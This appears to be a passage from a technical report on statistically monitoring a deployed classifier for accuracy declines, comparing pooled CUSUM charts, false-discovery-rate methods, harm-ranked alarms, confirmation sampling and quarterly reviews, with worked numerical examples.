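A team can replace 200 charts with one by expressing every measure in sigmas and charting the average. If the measures are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07 sigma. If every measure then falls by a quarter of a sigma, the average falls by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations, and the chart would detect the drop within a check or two. With only one chart, an ARL₀ of 90 days is enough to meet the overseer's limit.

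A decline in a single measure barely shows in the average. A fall of a full sigma in one measure lowers the average by only 0.07 of the average's own sigma. A CUSUM on the average with k = 0.5 and an ARL₀ of 90 days would take about 66 days to raise an alarm, compared with 90 days to raise a false one. The measure's own chart would have caught the fall in 18 days, even with the stricter limit.

An average also lets gains in some measures offset losses in others. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by summing the measures' separate CUSUMs. A CUSUM never falls below zero, so an improvement in one measure can't cancel a decline in another. But the combined noise from 199 healthy measures can still hide a decline in a single bad one.

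Other methods give less weight to weak evidence. One of them, by Xie and Siegmund, assumes that a change affects each measure with probability p, and adds up

log(1 − p + p × e^evidence)

over all the measures. With p = 0.1, evidence of 1 counts as only 0.16, while evidence of 10 counts as 7.7. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 data streams and found that methods of this kind were fastest when very few streams changed. Their advantage shrank as the change spread to more streams, where a method designed for widespread changes did increasingly well. Halme and Koivunen suggest running one of each kind in parallel.

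To pool measures, the team also needs to know how they are correlated. In simulations with ten measures, *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream with Cross-Sectional Dependence* (Wu and Wu, 2022) found that ignoring a shared source of noise made false alarms far more frequent. With 200 measures, a correlation of just 0.05 between each pair makes the average 3.3 times as noisy as it would be with independent measures. If the team assumes independence, a limit it sets at three sigma from the reference is actually only 0.9 sigma away, and a healthy system crosses it about once every three checks. Reviewers who grade the same set of messages for several measures could easily create a correlation of that size.

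### Controlling the share of false discoveries

A pooled alarm doesn't show the overseer which measure has changed. Methods that control the false-discovery rate flag individual measures and limit the expected share of false flags. At a rate of 5%, about one flagged decline in 20 would be false.

That promise is hard to keep when people look at the charts because an alarm has gone off. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if nothing has changed, the first alarm is always false. Any set of charts with a finite ARL₀ therefore has a false-discovery rate of 100% at that moment. They also simulated 100 healthy streams, using a method that keeps the rate at 5% on any date chosen in advance. It still made a false report within 400 checks in 91% of runs.

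Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the ratio of the false-discovery rate to the expected number of checks before the team stops monitoring to act on a report. If this ratio never exceeds α, a team that expects to monitor for 400 checks has a false-discovery rate of at most 400α. Keeping that rate to at most 5% therefore requires α = 0.05/400, or 0.000125.

Their method calculates an e-detector for each of K streams, using the betting approach described earlier, and ranks the streams from highest to lowest. It then finds the largest number r for which the r-th highest value is at least

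K / (αr)

and reports the top r streams. With 100 streams, a stream that changes alone needs a value of 800,000. If ten change together, each needs only 80,000. A simpler method requires 800,000 from every stream, however many have changed.

The table compares these methods with separate charts that use a limit of 8,000 regardless of the number of streams. The delay is the average number of checks a method took to flag 80% of the streams that had shifted by half a sigma.

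| Method | Runs with a false alarm within 400 checks when nothing changed | Delay, 10 of 100 streams changed | Delay, 50 of 100 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Same high limit for every stream | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| False-discovery method | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The false-discovery method removes much of the delay that the high limit adds, and it does better when more streams change. These simulations used sudden shifts, so they don't measure the delay in detecting a slow decline.

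When only one subgroup declines, the other streams add no evidence, so that subgroup's statistic has to reach 800,000 instead of 8,000. For a half-sigma shift, this takes about 37 more checks. The method also treats all false reports as equally bad and all real declines as equally important.

Keeping the false-discovery rate low forever delays detection even more. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that keep the rate low by raising the limits over time, much as an alpha-investing budget with no end date shrinks. A decline that starts late can therefore take very long to detect, so these methods are a poor fit for a system that may start to decline after years of good updates.

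### Ranking alarms by estimated harm

An overseer who has time for only two investigations a month can start with the alarms that suggest the most harm. Fewer false alarms then take up the overseer's time, although the monitors still raise just as many. A simple way to rank alarms is to multiply the estimated drop in accuracy by the number of decisions it affects. A one-point drop across the classifier's 10,000 weekly messages causes 100 extra errors a week, while an 18-point drop in a group that sends 100 messages a week causes 18.

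With that score, the small group comes second even though its members are much worse off. Ranking by the size of the drop would instead put small groups too high. If reviewers grade only four messages a week from a group, one sigma is 13.6 points, so many of the largest apparent drops will be noise. A team could reserve some investigations for small groups and have reviewers grade more of those groups' messages before investigating.

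Slow declines also start at the bottom of the list. The one in the running example causes only ten extra errors in its first week, but 2,100 over 20 weeks. Ranking alarms by projected harm would move it up, although early estimates of the slope are noisy. Raising an alarm's score the longer it waits would stop newer alarms from pushing it down indefinitely.

### Grading more cases before calling a person

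A team can also grade more decisions after an automatic alarm, and call the overseer only if the new results confirm a decline. Suppose automatic scores supply the 200 daily measures, and each chart has an ARL₀ of 2,000. Together, the charts raise a false alarm about every ten days. After each alarm, reviewers grade 1,600 fresh decisions of the kind that triggered it. If the normal accuracy is 92%, sigma for this sample is 0.68 points. The team calls the overseer only if accuracy in the sample is below about 91.2%, which happens by chance one time in nine when accuracy has not declined.

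The overseer then gets a false alarm about every 90 days, the same as with an ARL₀ of 18,000. But the first stage catches a one-sigma shift in 13 days instead of 18, though grading adds some time to the 13. This requires reviewers to grade about 1,100 extra decisions a week on average.

The second sample has to be new. The cases that set off the alarm probably include some bad luck, and counting them again would make a false alarm look real. Waiting to see whether the alarm stops works only for some monitors. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), so a short delay would have removed many of them. A CUSUM that has crossed its limit may stay above it for several checks even if nothing is wrong, so a continuing alarm is weak evidence of a real problem.

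The second test can miss small losses. With its sample of 1,600, it would confirm a two-point loss about 94% of the time, a one-point loss 60% of the time and a half-point loss only about a third of the time. If the team resets the chart to zero after each failed confirmation, evidence of a slow decline has to build up from scratch each time. The team can prevent this by keeping the sum, or by combining the new sample with those from earlier alarms on the same chart.

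The second sample also has to come from the group whose chart raised the alarm. Suppose accuracy has collapsed for customers who write in a second language but risen slightly for everyone else. A chart for the smaller group would raise an alarm, but a random sample of all customers could still show 92% accuracy, and the team would dismiss the alarm.

The closest theory covers how to choose which streams to watch when a team can't watch them all. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule by Dragalin that follows one stream until its CUSUM either reaches the alarm limit or returns to zero, and moves to the next stream if it returns to zero. Under Dragalin's assumptions, no other rule detects a change much sooner when false alarms are very rare. Another rule follows the streams with the highest sums, but adds a small amount to the sum of every unwatched stream at each check. This keeps the team from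 ignoring any stream for long, which matters if a decline begins in one that has always looked healthy.

### Scheduled reviews of the total change

A scheduled review compares the current system with the version at launch, whether or not an alarm has gone off. It can reveal losses that the other designs hide, for example because someone has muted a chart, dismissed an alarm or updated a reference.

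There is no settled schedule for such reviews. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often to check, whether "continuous" monitoring meant continuous, and whether dates or events should trigger a check. Some wanted a long-term view instead of one driven by incidents. Rao and colleagues list the extra work of tracking performance over long periods as a barrier to monitoring.

In the running example, a quarterly review could combine 13 weekly samples, or 5,200 graded messages, with a sigma of 0.38 points. Accuracy would average 0.7 points below the launch figure in the first quarter of the decline, or 1.9 sigma, which could still be chance. In the second quarter it would average 2.0 points below, or more than five sigma. The review would clearly show the decline after 26 weeks, while a CUSUM with a limit of 5 would catch it in about 17. Reviews can back up the charts but can't replace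 them. The interval between reviews limits how much damage can build up unseen. With an expert review every couple of years, as Feng and colleagues suggest, this decline could reach about ten points if nothing else caught it.

The reviewers will also get more false alarms if they look at all 200 measures. At each review, about nine healthy measures would be more than two sigma from their launch values by chance. With a three-sigma limit, there would be about one false alarm every two reviews.

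Even a good review can miss a slow loss in a small group. If a group sends 1% of the messages, a quarter's sample contains only 52 from it, and sigma is 3.8 points. A loss of 0.1 points a week would average 4.6 points in the fourth quarter, or 1.2 sigma. To detect the loss within a year, reviewers would have to grade many more of that group's messages than a random sample provides.
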